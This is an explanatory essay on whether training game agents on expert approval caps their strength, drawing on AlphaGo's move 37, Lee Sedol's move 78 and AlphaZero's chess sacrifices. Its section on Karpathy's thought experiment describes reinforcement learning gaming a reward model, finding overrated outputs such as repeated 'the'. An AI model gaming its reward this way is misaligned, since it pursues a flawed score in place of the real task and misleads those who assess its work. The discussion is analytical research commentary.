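# Engine moves that experts misjudged, and how a game agent trained on expert approval would have fared

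## Training on results and training on approval

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of the board. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to commentators, but it won that game. Chess and poker programs have since made moves that also looked like mistakes at first.

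Such moves have become evidence in an argument about how to train AI, which Kahn (2026) summarizes in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. Companies that train chatbots often have people rate the answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If people had rated AlphaGo's moves this way, they might have given move 37 a thumbs down, and the training would then have steered the program away from similar moves.

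The judges may well have been inclined to reject move 37, but that doesn't establish the ceiling claim, which is that an agent trained on people's approval cannot become much stronger than the people who approve. A player in a long game of Go makes more than a hundred moves, and good judges might misjudge only a handful of them. An agent that never learned to play that handful could still win by playing all the others more steadily than any human does.

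### How a program chooses a move

Take a position from the middle of a game, with Black to move. White has a group of six stones on the right side that Black might still capture, and the left side of the board is mostly empty. Black has two natural moves: attack the white group, or take the open space on the left. (The position and all the figures that go with it are invented.)

A policy is the rule by which the program picks a move. In AlphaGo it is a neural network that assigns a probability to every legal move. Here it might assign 60% to the attack, 30% to the move on the left, and the remaining 10% to some two hundred other points combined. A value function estimates the chance of winning from a given position. If it puts Black's chances at 55% after the attack and 52% after the move on the left, the attack looks better by both measures.

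Search means looking ahead before choosing. The program tries the attack, then White's replies, and finds a reply that rescues the six stones and cuts off two black ones. The value function puts Black's chances in that position at only 41%. If Black plays on the left instead, White's best reply still leaves Black with a 51% chance. White will presumably find the good reply in either case, so the program should play on the left, even though its initial evaluation favored the attack.

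No program can search every line of Go to the end. According to *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (Jang, 2026), people had long considered the game intractable for search. AlphaGo got around this by combining search with a policy and a value function. The policy narrows the search to a few promising moves in each position, and the value function means the program doesn't have to play every line out to the end of the game.

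The networks improve through self-play. The program plays both colours, and the rules determine the winner at the end. Suppose it takes the left side and Black wins 150 moves later. Training then moves the value function's estimates for this position and the others in the game a little towards a win for Black. In versions of AlphaGo from 2017 on, training also moves the policy towards the move the search chose, so the left side's probability might rise from 30% to 35%. The next search starts from a better policy and a better value function, so it finds even better moves. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Jang, says the advantage is that the search supplies a better move to learn from at every turn, so the program does not have to work out which of its many moves won the game.

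### Where the reward comes from

In self-play of this kind, the only outside feedback is the result of the game. This training signal is called outcome reward, and it might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If taking the left side wins more often, training over many games will make the agent more likely to do it, even if experts find the move ugly. The drawback is that the signal carries little information, because it is only one number for a whole game.

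Approval reward comes instead from a person, called a rater, who judges how good a move or a position is. The rater might mark the attack as better than the left side, or the other way round. That gives the program something to learn from at every move, and it works in fields where there is no final score. Training on approval is standard for chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to get more of a reward.) *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes RLHF as putting human experts in the place of the value function that a machine would otherwise have to estimate. In the Go position, the rater's opinion of the board replaces the 55% and the 52%.

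Training on approval differs from imitation learning, which trains a program to predict the moves that people played. AlphaGo's first policy network learned by imitation from records of human games, before training switched to self-play. An agent trained on approval makes its own moves and learns which ones people like when shown them. These can differ a good deal from the moves people would play themselves. For example, a rater who would never have thought of the move on the left may still see that it is good once it is on the board.

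A program in training plays far more moves than raters could judge. Developers therefore collect a limited number of judgments and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts how the raters would judge positions they haven't seen. Raters usually compare two options, because people find it easier to say which is better than to score either one out of ten. Developers then need a way to convert these comparisons into numerical scores.

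The usual solution is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every position a score r, and suppose that the probability of a rater preferring position A to position B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal scores the probability is one half. If 75 of 100 raters choose A over B, the odds are 3 to 1, and the corresponding score difference is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If 60 of 100 then prefer B to a third position, C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and B scores about 0.41 above C. Nobody has compared A with C, but A now scores about 1.50 above C, which gives odds of 4.5 to 1 and predicts that about 82 raters in 100 would choose A. A reward model scores millions of positions in the same way. Its training adjusts the network, comparison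 by comparison, to make the raters' actual choices more probable under the formula.

Elo ratings in chess use the same curve on a different scale (a difference of 1.10 is about 190 Elo points), but they are fitted to game results and so measure who wins, whereas scores fitted to opinions measure what raters like. How far the two agree depends on the kind of mistake that raters make. If each rater errs at random and is right 60% of the time, the better position still comes out ahead, and more raters make the ranking more reliable. But if 75 out of 100 prefer the worse position because they all learned the same rule of thumb, the worse position gets the higher score, and asking another thousand people only makes the estimate of that wrong score more precise. An error that most raters make in the same direction is called a shared bias, and if the experts did misjudge move 37, their error was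 presumably of this kind.

### The ceiling claim

The best-known statement of the claim is an essay by David Silver, a central member of the team behind AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In the essay, written as a chapter for an MIT Press book, they object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an agent's action, or compares several alternatives, before anyone has seen the results. They write that relying on this "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because an agent trained this way cannot find better strategies if the rater underappreciates them.

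People who repeat the sentence tend to leave out the word "usually". Silver and Sutton leave it out themselves four pages later, where they write that, with training centred on human judgment, "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". That is a much stronger claim. The original sentence rules out only strategies that raters would mark down. An agent could still find a strategy that no human has thought of but that raters would approve of immediately, and this would go beyond existing human knowledge in the ordinary sense.

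Silver and Sutton want rewards to be grounded, meaning that the signal should come from the consequences of an action. This doesn't exclude humans from the loop, because they accept that people can report consequences, and they even sketch a system in which users' satisfaction adjusts which measurements the agent should pursue. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that it will be tasty gives a prejudgment. By the same standard, a Go teacher who grades a move as soon as it is played is prejudging it, while one who grades it fifty moves later, after the fight is settled, has seen at least some of its consequences.

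Silver and Sutton cite programs that learned from outcomes and did very well. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo for Go, chess and shogi, found new strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof, a system for mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs, most of them written by human mathematicians over many years, and generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker. They add a historical argument that an agent trained on the expert answers of a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and could not have corrected itself without running its own experiments. This is good evidence for outcome reward but weaker evidence that training on approval limits an agent to its raters' level, since the essay describes no game program that trained on approval and then stopped improving at that level.

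Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, and by others' accounts the view has hardened a little since. According to Kahn, a person familiar with Silver's thinking said that the company aims at a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Kahn also ascribes to "purists such as Silver" the view that AI must discard human knowledge and learn from scratch. The essay does not go that far, and AlphaProof began with human proofs. Kahn also quotes Silver himself on wanting to go beyond what humans know, but those words date from a podcast of April 2025. Sovereign AI (2026), a British state fund that has invested in the company, describes the company's purpose more mildly, as building systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. In September 2026 the company was still committed to reinforcement learning,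 as Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. It had raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. Sutton has also co-founded a firm, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Investors evidently find the programme attractive, but their interest is not evidence for or against a ceiling.

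### Karpathy's thought experiment

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, considered what it would have looked like to train AlphaGo on approval. In *RLHF is just barely RL* (Karpathy, 2024), he was mostly complaining about chatbots. He used AlphaGo, which was rewarded for winning, as an example of reinforcement learning done properly, and asked readers to imagine it trained the way chatbots are.

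To train a Go program on approval, developers would show human labellers pairs of board states and ask which one they like better. After collecting, say, 100,000 of these comparisons, they would train a reward model to agree with the labellers on average. This network would imitate what Karpathy calls the labellers' "vibe check" of the board. The developers would then use reinforcement learning to teach the program to play moves leading to positions that the reward model scores highly, whether or not those moves win games. Karpathy thought it clear that this "would not have led anywhere too interesting in Go", for two reasons that he called fundamental and separate.

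One problem is that the labellers' judgments are a poor proxy for the program's real task, because what they like is only loosely connected with winning. When approval and winning conflict, the program learns to please the labellers. Kahn's example of a thumbs-down for move 37 refers to this failure.

The other reason, which Karpathy considered much worse, is that the program would learn to game the reward model. The reward model is trained on 100,000 comparisons, so it covers at most 200,000 positions, roughly as many as occur in a thousand games and a tiny fraction of those possible in Go. Some of the positions that no labeller saw are bad but get a very high score by accident. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it finds these positions. Karpathy's example from chatbots is a model that begins to answer many questions with "The the the the the the" because the reward model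 happens to rate that as excellent. Developers can add the bad example to the training data, but the program will find another. In practice, he wrote, they stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, before the program starts gaming the reward model.

These failures would look different on a Go board. A program that suffered only from the poor proxy would play the moves its labellers admire, including the mistaken ones, and might be rather good if the labellers were professionals. A program that had learned to game the reward model could play terrible moves and end up far weaker than its labellers, who would reject those moves at once if shown the position. This gaming depends on the network that predicts the experts' approval and on how strongly the program is optimised against it, so it doesn't support the idea that experts fail to recognise brilliant moves.

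Karpathy also explained why approval works as well as it does, and his explanation counts against the ceiling claim. For many tasks, it is easier to choose a good answer than to produce one. An ordinary person will struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several. Training on such choices can therefore make a program better at a task than its raters are. He was talking about chatbots, and he did not say whether the same gap exists in Go, where judging a position may take almost as much skill as playing it.

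He didn't need to settle that, because in Go the real reward is easy to check and nobody can cheat it. Go programs therefore don't need to train on approval, and the experiment is interesting mainly for what it suggests about fields where results are hard to score. His enthusiasm for reinforcement learning has limits in those fields too. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* reports his later doubts about using it for language models.

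### What the thought experiment leaves open

Karpathy sketched the experiment in a paragraph and left open several choices that determine the answer. One is how strong the labellers are, since beginners and professionals would produce very different reward models. Four other choices matter at least as much.

Raters can judge moves or positions. Karpathy has them compare positions, while in the story about move 37 they judge a move. Someone who dislikes a move may like the position it leads to twenty moves later. If the program is rewarded for reaching positions that raters like, and is trained to maximize reward over the whole game, it can learn to play a move they dislike in order to reach such a position. It can't learn this if raters score each move as it is played and the program is trained to maximize only that score.

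Raters can judge a move before or after the result is known. Silver and Sutton call a rating made before the result prejudgment, and their claim about a ceiling applies only to such ratings. A rating after the result comes from someone who has seen the continuation or knows who won. In the extreme case, raters approve of whatever the winner did, and approval reward becomes the same as outcome reward.

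A single batch of comparisons, like Karpathy's 100,000, records only what raters thought when it was collected. But Go players study strong programs and change their minds, as they did after AlphaZero. If developers keep collecting comparisons from people who have watched the program win with strange moves, the raters' standards may rise along with the program's play, and so may any ceiling those standards put on it. New comparisons would also catch some of the positions where the program had been exploiting flaws in the reward model.

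Lastly, the program can play with or without search. Karpathy mentions only the reinforcement learning, but AlphaGo also relied on search, both in training and in its match games. If a reward model replaced the value function, search could help a great deal near the end of a game. Almost any player can tell who is ahead once the borders are closed, so the scores there should be about right, and search could use them to evaluate earlier positions where the raters would have been guessing. In the opening, the end of the game is too far away for search to reach, and search might do harm. It picks the line that leads to the highest score, and in a large enough tree that may well be a position the reward model scores too high.

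## Move 37 and other Go moves that experts misread

AlphaGo played Black in its second game against Lee Sedol, in Seoul on 10 March 2016, and broke with professional habit even before move 37. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, a blog post from the same day, Kierulf (2016) picked out move 13, where Black turned to the top of the board although professionals would first have extended their position at the bottom, and move 15, a threat that players usually save for much later. At move 37, the one people remember, Black placed a stone diagonally above a white stone on the right side, one line further from the edge than professionals thought sensible.

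### Live reactions and later verdicts

Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) lists the English-language commentators as Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank (nine dan), and Chris Garlock, managing editor of the American Go E-Journal. One called the move very strange, and the other said, "I thought it was a mistake."

Later pages sometimes attribute this second remark to Redmond. One of them, *Move 37*, also puts the stone at K10, the centre of the board, when it was at P10. A report from the time, *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), names neither speaker, but it describes the one who found the move strange as an enormously talented Go player. That sounds like Redmond, so the famous second remark probably came from Garlock, the less expert of the two commentators.

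It is also unclear what kind of mistake he meant. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an interview in which David Silver recalls that players suspected an error by the operator who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then took it off. According to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, one commentator said the move seemed original while he checked his screens in case something had gone wrong. Someone who wonders whether a move is a slip of the hand finds it odd but hasn't yet decided whether it is bad.

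Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played move 37. The documentary about the match shows him smoking on an empty terrace at the time, according to a review in the American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries*. In the popular version he sees the move and walks out in shock, and one commentator guessed on air that he had gone to wash his face. When he came back, he spent nearly fifteen minutes of his two hours for the game on his reply.

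Lucas Baker was explaining the game to colleagues at DeepMind's London office. Marc Lanctot, who was there, told Dharna and colleagues that Baker paused, tried to work out the reason for the move, and said he wouldn't expect to see it in a human game. For the next hour or two, nobody in the room knew how the game would go.

The harshest verdict is hearsay from a forum thread begun by emeraldemon, *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*. One poster had read that Gu Li, a top Chinese professional, and some of his colleagues had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and called it the level of a four- or five-dan professional. The poster wasn't sure they meant the shoulder hit. Even if they did, the remark was more condescending than damning, since a five-dan professional is a very strong player. Another poster thought Takemiya, a nine-dan who had played similar moves even further from the edge, would have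 approved.

Fan Hui's reaction is the most useful for the argument about training. Fan, a two-dan professional and European champion, had lost all five of his formal games against AlphaGo in October 2015, then spent five months advising the team and playing against the program. He also found the move odd at first, but by his account, after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the eighteen black stones already on the board. He said, "It's not a human move," and kept calling it beautiful. He told this story after AlphaGo had won, so hindsight may have affected it. Still, it suggests that a professional could come to approve of move 37 without seeing the rest of the game, at least if he was used to the program's style.

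The verdicts that Google collected after the game do little to settle the matter, because neither Redmond nor Yoo Changhyuk mentioned the shoulder hit. Redmond praised the beauty of the opening in general. Yoo, a nine-dan who commentated in Korean, blamed the defeat on mistakes that Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time.

### Why a fifth-line shoulder hit looked wrong

Go players count lines from the edge of the board. Stones on the third line secure territory along the side, and stones on the fourth line exert influence towards the centre, as *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) explains. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone, usually to stop the opponent's area from growing towards the centre. The opponent often responds by pushing underneath. Each player then builds a row of stones, with the opponent's row taking the side and the other facing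 the centre.

How much territory Black gives White in this trade depends on the line. If White pushes along the third line, each new stone has two points beneath it that are likely to become White's territory, and on the fourth line each has three. Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line against a stone on the fourth, so it offered White about 50% more territory than the ordinary version would have. In return, Black got influence over the centre, which nobody can count in points. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* observes that Go players usually avoid exchanges that "pay a definite price for uncertain profit".

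Silver says players are taught that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line, and the rule is presumably sound in most positions. But it concerns two stones near one edge, and the influence Black gained from move 37 was valuable because of stones elsewhere on the board. Kierulf thought that move 37 made Black's unorthodox play at the bottom work, and Black ended up with ten points of territory there. Professionals had all learned the same rule, so any error it caused here would have been a shared bias.

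### How AlphaGo came to play it

During the game, Silver knew no more about move 37 than anyone else. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of AlphaGo's creators as saying that the developers made the data sets and the training algorithms but had "no idea what moves it will come up with". After the game, Silver looked up the calculation in the control room and found that the policy had put the probability of a human playing the move at one in ten thousand.

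This number is often misreported as a one-in-ten-thousand chance of winning. It is an estimate, learned from records of human games, of how likely a person was to play the move. The board had 325 empty points, so a player choosing at random would have been about thirty times as likely to play it. That gap is less damning than it sounds, because in most positions a few natural moves take up nearly all of the probability. The number also doesn't measure how people would have rated the move once they saw it.

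In AlphaGo, the prediction only guided the search. The paper on the program in *Nature*, Silver (2016), explains how the policy and a value function work together. At every step, the search follows the move with the highest score, which in simplified form is:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the lines the search has tried after this move, from −1 (all look lost) to +1 (all look won). P is the policy's probability for the move. N is the number of lines the search has tried from the position, n is the number that began with this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried, and it is larger for moves a human would be likely to play.

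This example, with invented figures, shows how the search can come to try a move with a probability of one in ten thousand. Let c be 5, and let an untried move start with a Q of 0. Suppose the leading candidate wins 55% of the time, so its Q is 0.10, and has had so many visits that its bonus is down to about 0.01, for a total of 0.11. After 10,000 lines, the unlikely move has a bonus of 0.05, which is still too low for the search to try it. After 60,000 lines, the bonus reaches 0.12, and the search tries the move for the first time. If the value function puts the winning chances there at 57%, Q becomes 0.14 and the search keeps returning to the move. After a thousand visits, the bonus is close to zero and the move's score depends almost entirely on its results.

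Human habit delayed the move, but whether AlphaGo played it depended on the value function it had learned from the results of self-play. If a reward model trained on expert opinion had evaluated the move instead, the first visit might have returned a Q of 0.02. The remaining exploration bonus would have brought the move's score to about 0.08, and the search would have gone back to the leading candidate.

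Some evidence suggests that AlphaGo arrived at the move late. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) quotes Fan's commentary, which he wrote with access to the program's data. According to Fan, AlphaGo had been predicting a different move and turned to the shoulder hit only after Lee played White 36. This fits a search that takes a long time to reach improbable moves, but White 36 may simply have changed the position enough to make the shoulder hit attractive.

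### How much the move gained

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has called move 37 the critical move that helped AlphaGo win the game, and Silver says that the pattern it made in the middle of the board won it. Analysis with later programs gives the move less credit. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, an open-source program that learned through self-play and is stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. KataGo rated it better to make another exchange of moves first and then play the same shoulder hit.

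That confirms the move was good, but not that it was decisive. In analyses with recent versions of KataGo, the estimated winning chances barely change around move 37, some other moves are about equally good, and Lee's reply was fine too. One recent network gives the shoulder hit a probability of about 25% before any search. A program that has learned from enough games played to a result therefore doesn't need to search deeply to find it.

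This weakens move 37 as an example of the harm of training on expert approval. If expert raters had trained AlphaGo to play a conventional move instead, its chances of winning that game would have been almost the same. The surprise may have helped against Lee, which KataGo's estimate leaves out, but any bizarre move that wasn't bad might have helped in the same way. The raters' prejudice would do real damage only if it affected many positions, or a few where a lot was at stake.

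Some of AlphaGo's other innovations are better candidates for moves that experts misjudged. DeepMind describes a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, which leads only to defeat according to a Go saying, for only four points of territory at the side. Most players would have rejected this instantly, but it kept White's stones separated, and AlphaGo later wore down White's influence and won. Another candidate is the early invasion of the corner at the 3-3 point, three lines from both edges. Players had long disparaged it because the textbook version gave the opponent too much influence for the opening. AlphaGo left out some of the textbook exchanges, and professionals soon took an interest.

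This kind of invasion is possible in many games, so an agent that learned to avoid it would make the same mistake repeatedly. That is closer to the kind of error that would limit how strong an agent trained on expert approval could become. But DeepMind chose these examples to show the program's discoveries, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts were right to reject an unusual move.

### Moves that nobody expected and everybody liked

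In the fifth game, AlphaGo played White, and its 40th move was a jump towards the centre that loosely linked its groups on both sides of the board. Fan (2016) writes in *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's official commentary, that the move surpassed the professionals' imagination, but that they all agreed it was right once they had seen it. Raters like these would have rewarded a move they could not have suggested themselves, a possibility that the strong version of the ceiling claim leaves out.

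Fan published the commentary months after the match, so the result may have influenced his memory of this agreement. He worked on it with Zhou Ruiyang and Gu Li, whose laughter the forum had reported, and the three could consult AlphaGo's evaluations (American Go E-Journal, 2016). Ratings from such a group are much better informed than a first impression on a live broadcast.

### Move 78, and what AlphaGo did next

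Lee won the fourth game, on 13 March, and most people credited his 78th move. He was playing White and was behind when he wedged a stone between two black stones in the centre. Redmond called the move brilliant, and Gu Li reportedly called it divine. AlphaGo answered on the wrong side, and White's group in the centre eventually broke out.

Players began examining the same day whether the wedge works against Black's best answer. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, apetresc (2016) asked what happens if Black replies at L10, directly below the wedge, instead of at K10 as AlphaGo did. According to replies in the thread, the nine-dan Kim Myungwan had found nothing for White after L10 in his commentary on an American stream, the five-dan Zhang Dongyue had also found nothing, and Cho Hyeyeon, another nine-dan, said that the wedge did not work. One poster had heard that Gu Li and Ke Jie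 knew of good variations for White, but nobody in the early discussion produced them.

Lee told the press conference that he had searched and found no other move, and that so much praise puzzled him. Most plausibly, he was losing and chose the move that was hardest for AlphaGo to answer correctly. The move failed in theory, but choosing it showed excellent judgment, because a player gives up nothing by setting a trap when every move loses against perfect play.

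Hassabis explained on Twitter that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when its value network estimated its chance of winning at around 70% (WGBH, *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer*, 2016). The estimate didn't collapse until move 87. For eight moves, the value function, which had learned from results, missed something very important about the position. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues note in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that experts judged AlphaGo's moves from 79 to 87 to be poor, and they trace the problem to the search, which had missed move 78.

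By the fourth game, the commentators had seen AlphaGo win three games with moves they didn't understand. *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI* describes some of its moves in that game as baffling and the commentators as unsure what to make of them. Experts who have been wrong about one strange move may hesitate to call the next one bad, so a rater might have given some of these moves the benefit of the doubt. In any scheme where raters keep working while the program improves, they can learn to excuse blunders as well as to trust good novelties.

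The fifth game was harder to judge. White's group on the left was in a promising fight when AlphaGo, playing White, made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that killed its own group. It looked like another blunder, but Fan checked the data and found that the program's estimate had barely moved, unlike in game 4. He called the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, but thought White was not behind on the whole board. The dead stones made White's next move, at the bottom, work where it would have failed earlier, and by move 68 AlphaGo's estimate was above 70%.

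A steady estimate is weak evidence that a move was good, though. The estimate had also been fairly high at move 79 of the previous game, when AlphaGo was about to lose control of the position. Fan concedes that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game. The exchange was probably a mistake that happened not to lose the game, and a rater would have had reason to mark it down.

### Slack moves in a won game

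Other moves looked bad to experts because AlphaGo chose moves by their chance of winning, while the experts also valued the size of the lead. A Go player who is ahead by ten points usually likes to keep all ten, but AlphaGo would often give some back. When it first played Fan in October 2015, it passed up a chance in the second game to capture some white stones in a corner, and its choice may have been the safer way to win.

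The reason is that a win by half a point and a win by thirty both earn a reward of 1. Suppose Black can play an ambitious move that wins by ten points 90% of the time and otherwise loses the game, or a quiet one that wins by one point 97% of the time (again, the figures are invented). Someone who counts territory will see that the quiet move gives up nine points and call it slack. A program that maximises its chance of winning will play it, because it loses three games in a hundred instead of ten.

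Not every slack move makes a win safer, however. If two moves both win 99.9% of the time, the program doesn't favor the one that keeps more territory, so it may give up a few points. The loss is harmless, but an expert who says the move loses points is right.

The final game shows this style at length. Fan writes that AlphaGo's estimate stood at 84% after move 90. When Lee approached its area in the centre, AlphaGo did not try to protect it, and after some exchanges at the bottom it played a solid jump at move 100. Its estimate rose to 86% by move 106 and 92% by move 144, while Lee tried and failed to recover. Fan took the jump as a sign that the program was very optimistic about the result, not as a slack move, which is how someone familiar with AlphaGo learns to read such a move. *Unraveling Go gaming nature by Ising Hamiltonian and common fate graphs* (2018) likewise remarks that AlphaGo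 is content to keep its advantage while human players usually seek absolute dominance, but this is a general impression of the games that the paper does not measure.

Raters who rewarded a large margin would have taught AlphaGo to play the ambitious move and lose seven more games in a hundred from positions like the one above, even if the raters understood the position. The developers could have avoided much of this by asking which move was more likely to win instead of which was better. Strong players understand playing safe when ahead, so they would presumably give a more useful answer to that question.

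### What approval would have taught

The best-known cases fit into a table that sorts moves by how experts received them and how good they seem to have been. AlphaGo's 20th move in the final game is an example of the ordinary moves that make up most of any game. Fan calls it mandatory, and a rater would have approved it with little hesitation.

| | Good move | Bad move, or one that fails against the best answer |
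|---|---|---|
| **Experts doubted it** | AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2. Approval would have discouraged it, at little cost in that position. | AlphaGo's moves 79 to 87 in game 4. Approval would have discouraged them, and rightly. |
| **Experts praised or accepted it** | AlphaGo's move 20 in game 5. Approval would have reinforced it. | Lee's move 78 in game 4. Approval would have encouraged a trap that works only if the opponent goes wrong. |

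People who tell the story of move 37 consider only the upper left cell, but an agent trained on approval would learn from all four. In two of them, the raters would have taught it the right lesson. In the upper right cell, they could have done better than the outcome reward, which penalizes AlphaGo's sound moves before move 79 as much as the errors that followed, because a rater could have identified move 79 as the point where the trouble began.

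The lower right cell is less serious than it looks, because Lee's trap made sense for a player who was already losing. The danger is that an agent could learn to favor the wedge itself and play it in positions where a quiet move was enough. Outcome reward can also reinforce a trap if the opponent falls for it and loses. In self-play, though, the opponent is learning too, and once it finds the refutation, the trap stops winning.

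Comparisons are also a poor measure of the size of an error. If 75 of 100 raters prefer a conventional move to move 37, and 75 of 100 prefer L10 to AlphaGo's actual reply in game 4, the Bradley-Terry formula gives both pairs the same difference in score. Yet the first choice hardly affected AlphaGo's chances of winning, while the second probably lost it the game. To measure that difference, developers would have to ask the raters how much a move gains or loses, or let the program search ahead to positions where the difference becomes obvious.

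Delaying the rating would help with some of these moves. A rater who saw the whole of game 2 would probably have forgiven move 37, as Redmond's praise for the opening suggests. But a rater who had just watched Lee win game 4 would have had good reason to praise move 78. To find its flaw, somebody had to ignore the result and work out what happens after L10.

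## AlphaZero's chess sacrifices and Libratus's poker bets

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. DeepMind then matched it against Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. In some of its wins it gave up pawns or pieces and gained only more freedom to move. Beginners learn not to do that, but grandmasters were mostly delighted, unlike the Go commentators who reacted to move 37.

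### Three sacrifices

DeepMind gave unpublished games and AlphaZero's evaluations to Sadler and Regan (2019), who wrote *Game Changer* about AlphaZero's play. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, recorded in his notes what he expected at several points as well as what happened.

In "Endgame class", AlphaZero had Black against Stockfish, with the queens gone and material level. Sadler thought one of Black's strongest assets was a pawn on a3, deep in White's side of the board. He expected AlphaZero to trade a bishop for White's knight and attack White's weak points. Instead, at move 31, it pushed another pawn and let the knight capture the one on a3. Stockfish took the pawn, which left its knight at the edge of the board while Black's pawns advanced on the other side and shut in White's king. By move 57, Black had a pawn that White could not stop from becoming a queen, and the game was over. Sadler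 wrote that the plan took him completely by surprise, though he thought his own plan probably wasn't bad either.

In "Exactly how to attack", AlphaZero played White and gave up two pawns on the side where Black's king stood. Sadler expected it to line up its pieces on one of the files this had opened, but it worked to open the centre. At move 30 it was still two pawns down. After searching only 64 positions, it estimated that it would score 65.7% of the available points, counting a draw as half a win. The policy gave 30% to a bishop move and 10% to a pawn push in the centre, but the value function rated the push at 87% and the bishop move at only 60%.

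AlphaZero gave up a pawn in the opening of "Risky rooks" and later a rook for a knight. It then used its remaining pieces to imprison Black's queen in the corner. The one move in this sequence that Sadler called strange was Stockfish's retreat of the queen into that corner, which his engines still recommended after six hours of analysis.

Human players had made the opening sacrifice before. Keene (2019) annotates what appears to be the same game in *Game changer*, a *Spectator* column, and marks Black's 15th move as the first new one. White was already a pawn down by then. Sadler also compares the trapped queen with a finish that Judit Polgar, one of the world's best players, found in 2000. Grandmasters had less to get used to here than Go professionals had with move 37.

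### Where the doubt came from

The clearest unfavorable evaluations of AlphaZero's sacrifices came from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine. It evaluated a position by adding up features that people had chosen and weighted, including mobility and material. For material, every piece has a preset value that changes only with the phase of the game, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains. Matthew Lai, an engineer on AlphaZero, told Sadler and Regan that conventional engines apply such features with little regard to whether they matter in the position, so the features' weights have to be low.

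Suppose a program gives up a pawn, worth 1.0, and its pieces gain mobility worth 0.3 (invented figures). A formula that adds these values scores the sacrifice at −0.7 until the search finds a way to win something back. AlphaZero's value function estimates the result of the game, so it can give mobility a lot of weight in one position and almost none in another.

*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) examines another game in which AlphaZero, playing White, was a pawn down in an endgame. It jokingly paraphrases Stockfish 8's evaluation as Black being a pawn up, though White may have some compensation. Its paraphrase for Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network, is that the others "screwed up". People designed the older formula, so its error was in a sense theirs, but a grandmaster looking at the board doesn't have to use it.

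Grandmasters responded much more warmly. Former world champion Garry Kasparov admitted in a *Science* editorial, *Chess a drosophila of reasoning* (2018), that he was pleased AlphaZero had a dynamic, open style like his own. Its positions looked "risky and aggressive" to him, but he concluded that the style reflected the truth about chess. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said AlphaZero had helped make him a different player, according to *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019) by Nielsen, who led Carlsen's team of analysts.

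Some people did object to the match itself. A poster in the forum thread *Game Changer (AlphaZero chess book)* complained of a fast time control and a limited version of Stockfish, and called the games shockingly bad. The poster was criticizing the quality of the opposition and didn't single out any sacrifice as a mistake.

All of these people knew who had won. The public first saw the games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which prints ten of them move by move with the result at the end. Sadler's surprise is the closest thing to a first impression, and he too wrote it down afterwards. He might well have rated the move that gave up the a3 pawn poorly if he had seen the position in "Endgame class" without the result, but he didn't say so. The sacrifices are therefore poor evidence that experts reject good moves, though they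 do show that experts can come to admire such moves after seeing them work.

### When raters like sacrifices

Approval of this kind creates a different problem for training, because an agent could learn to make too many bold sacrifices if grandmasters enjoy them. Grandmasters would notice if it gave away its queen for nothing, but they might approve of a sacrifice that activates its pieces and exposes the enemy king without quite making up for the lost material.

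*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports an attempt to teach grandmasters from AlphaZero's play. It describes a line AlphaZero calculated in which White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, then continues developing pieces. White has the better position because a black pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable, and would be lost if that pawn were not on h6.

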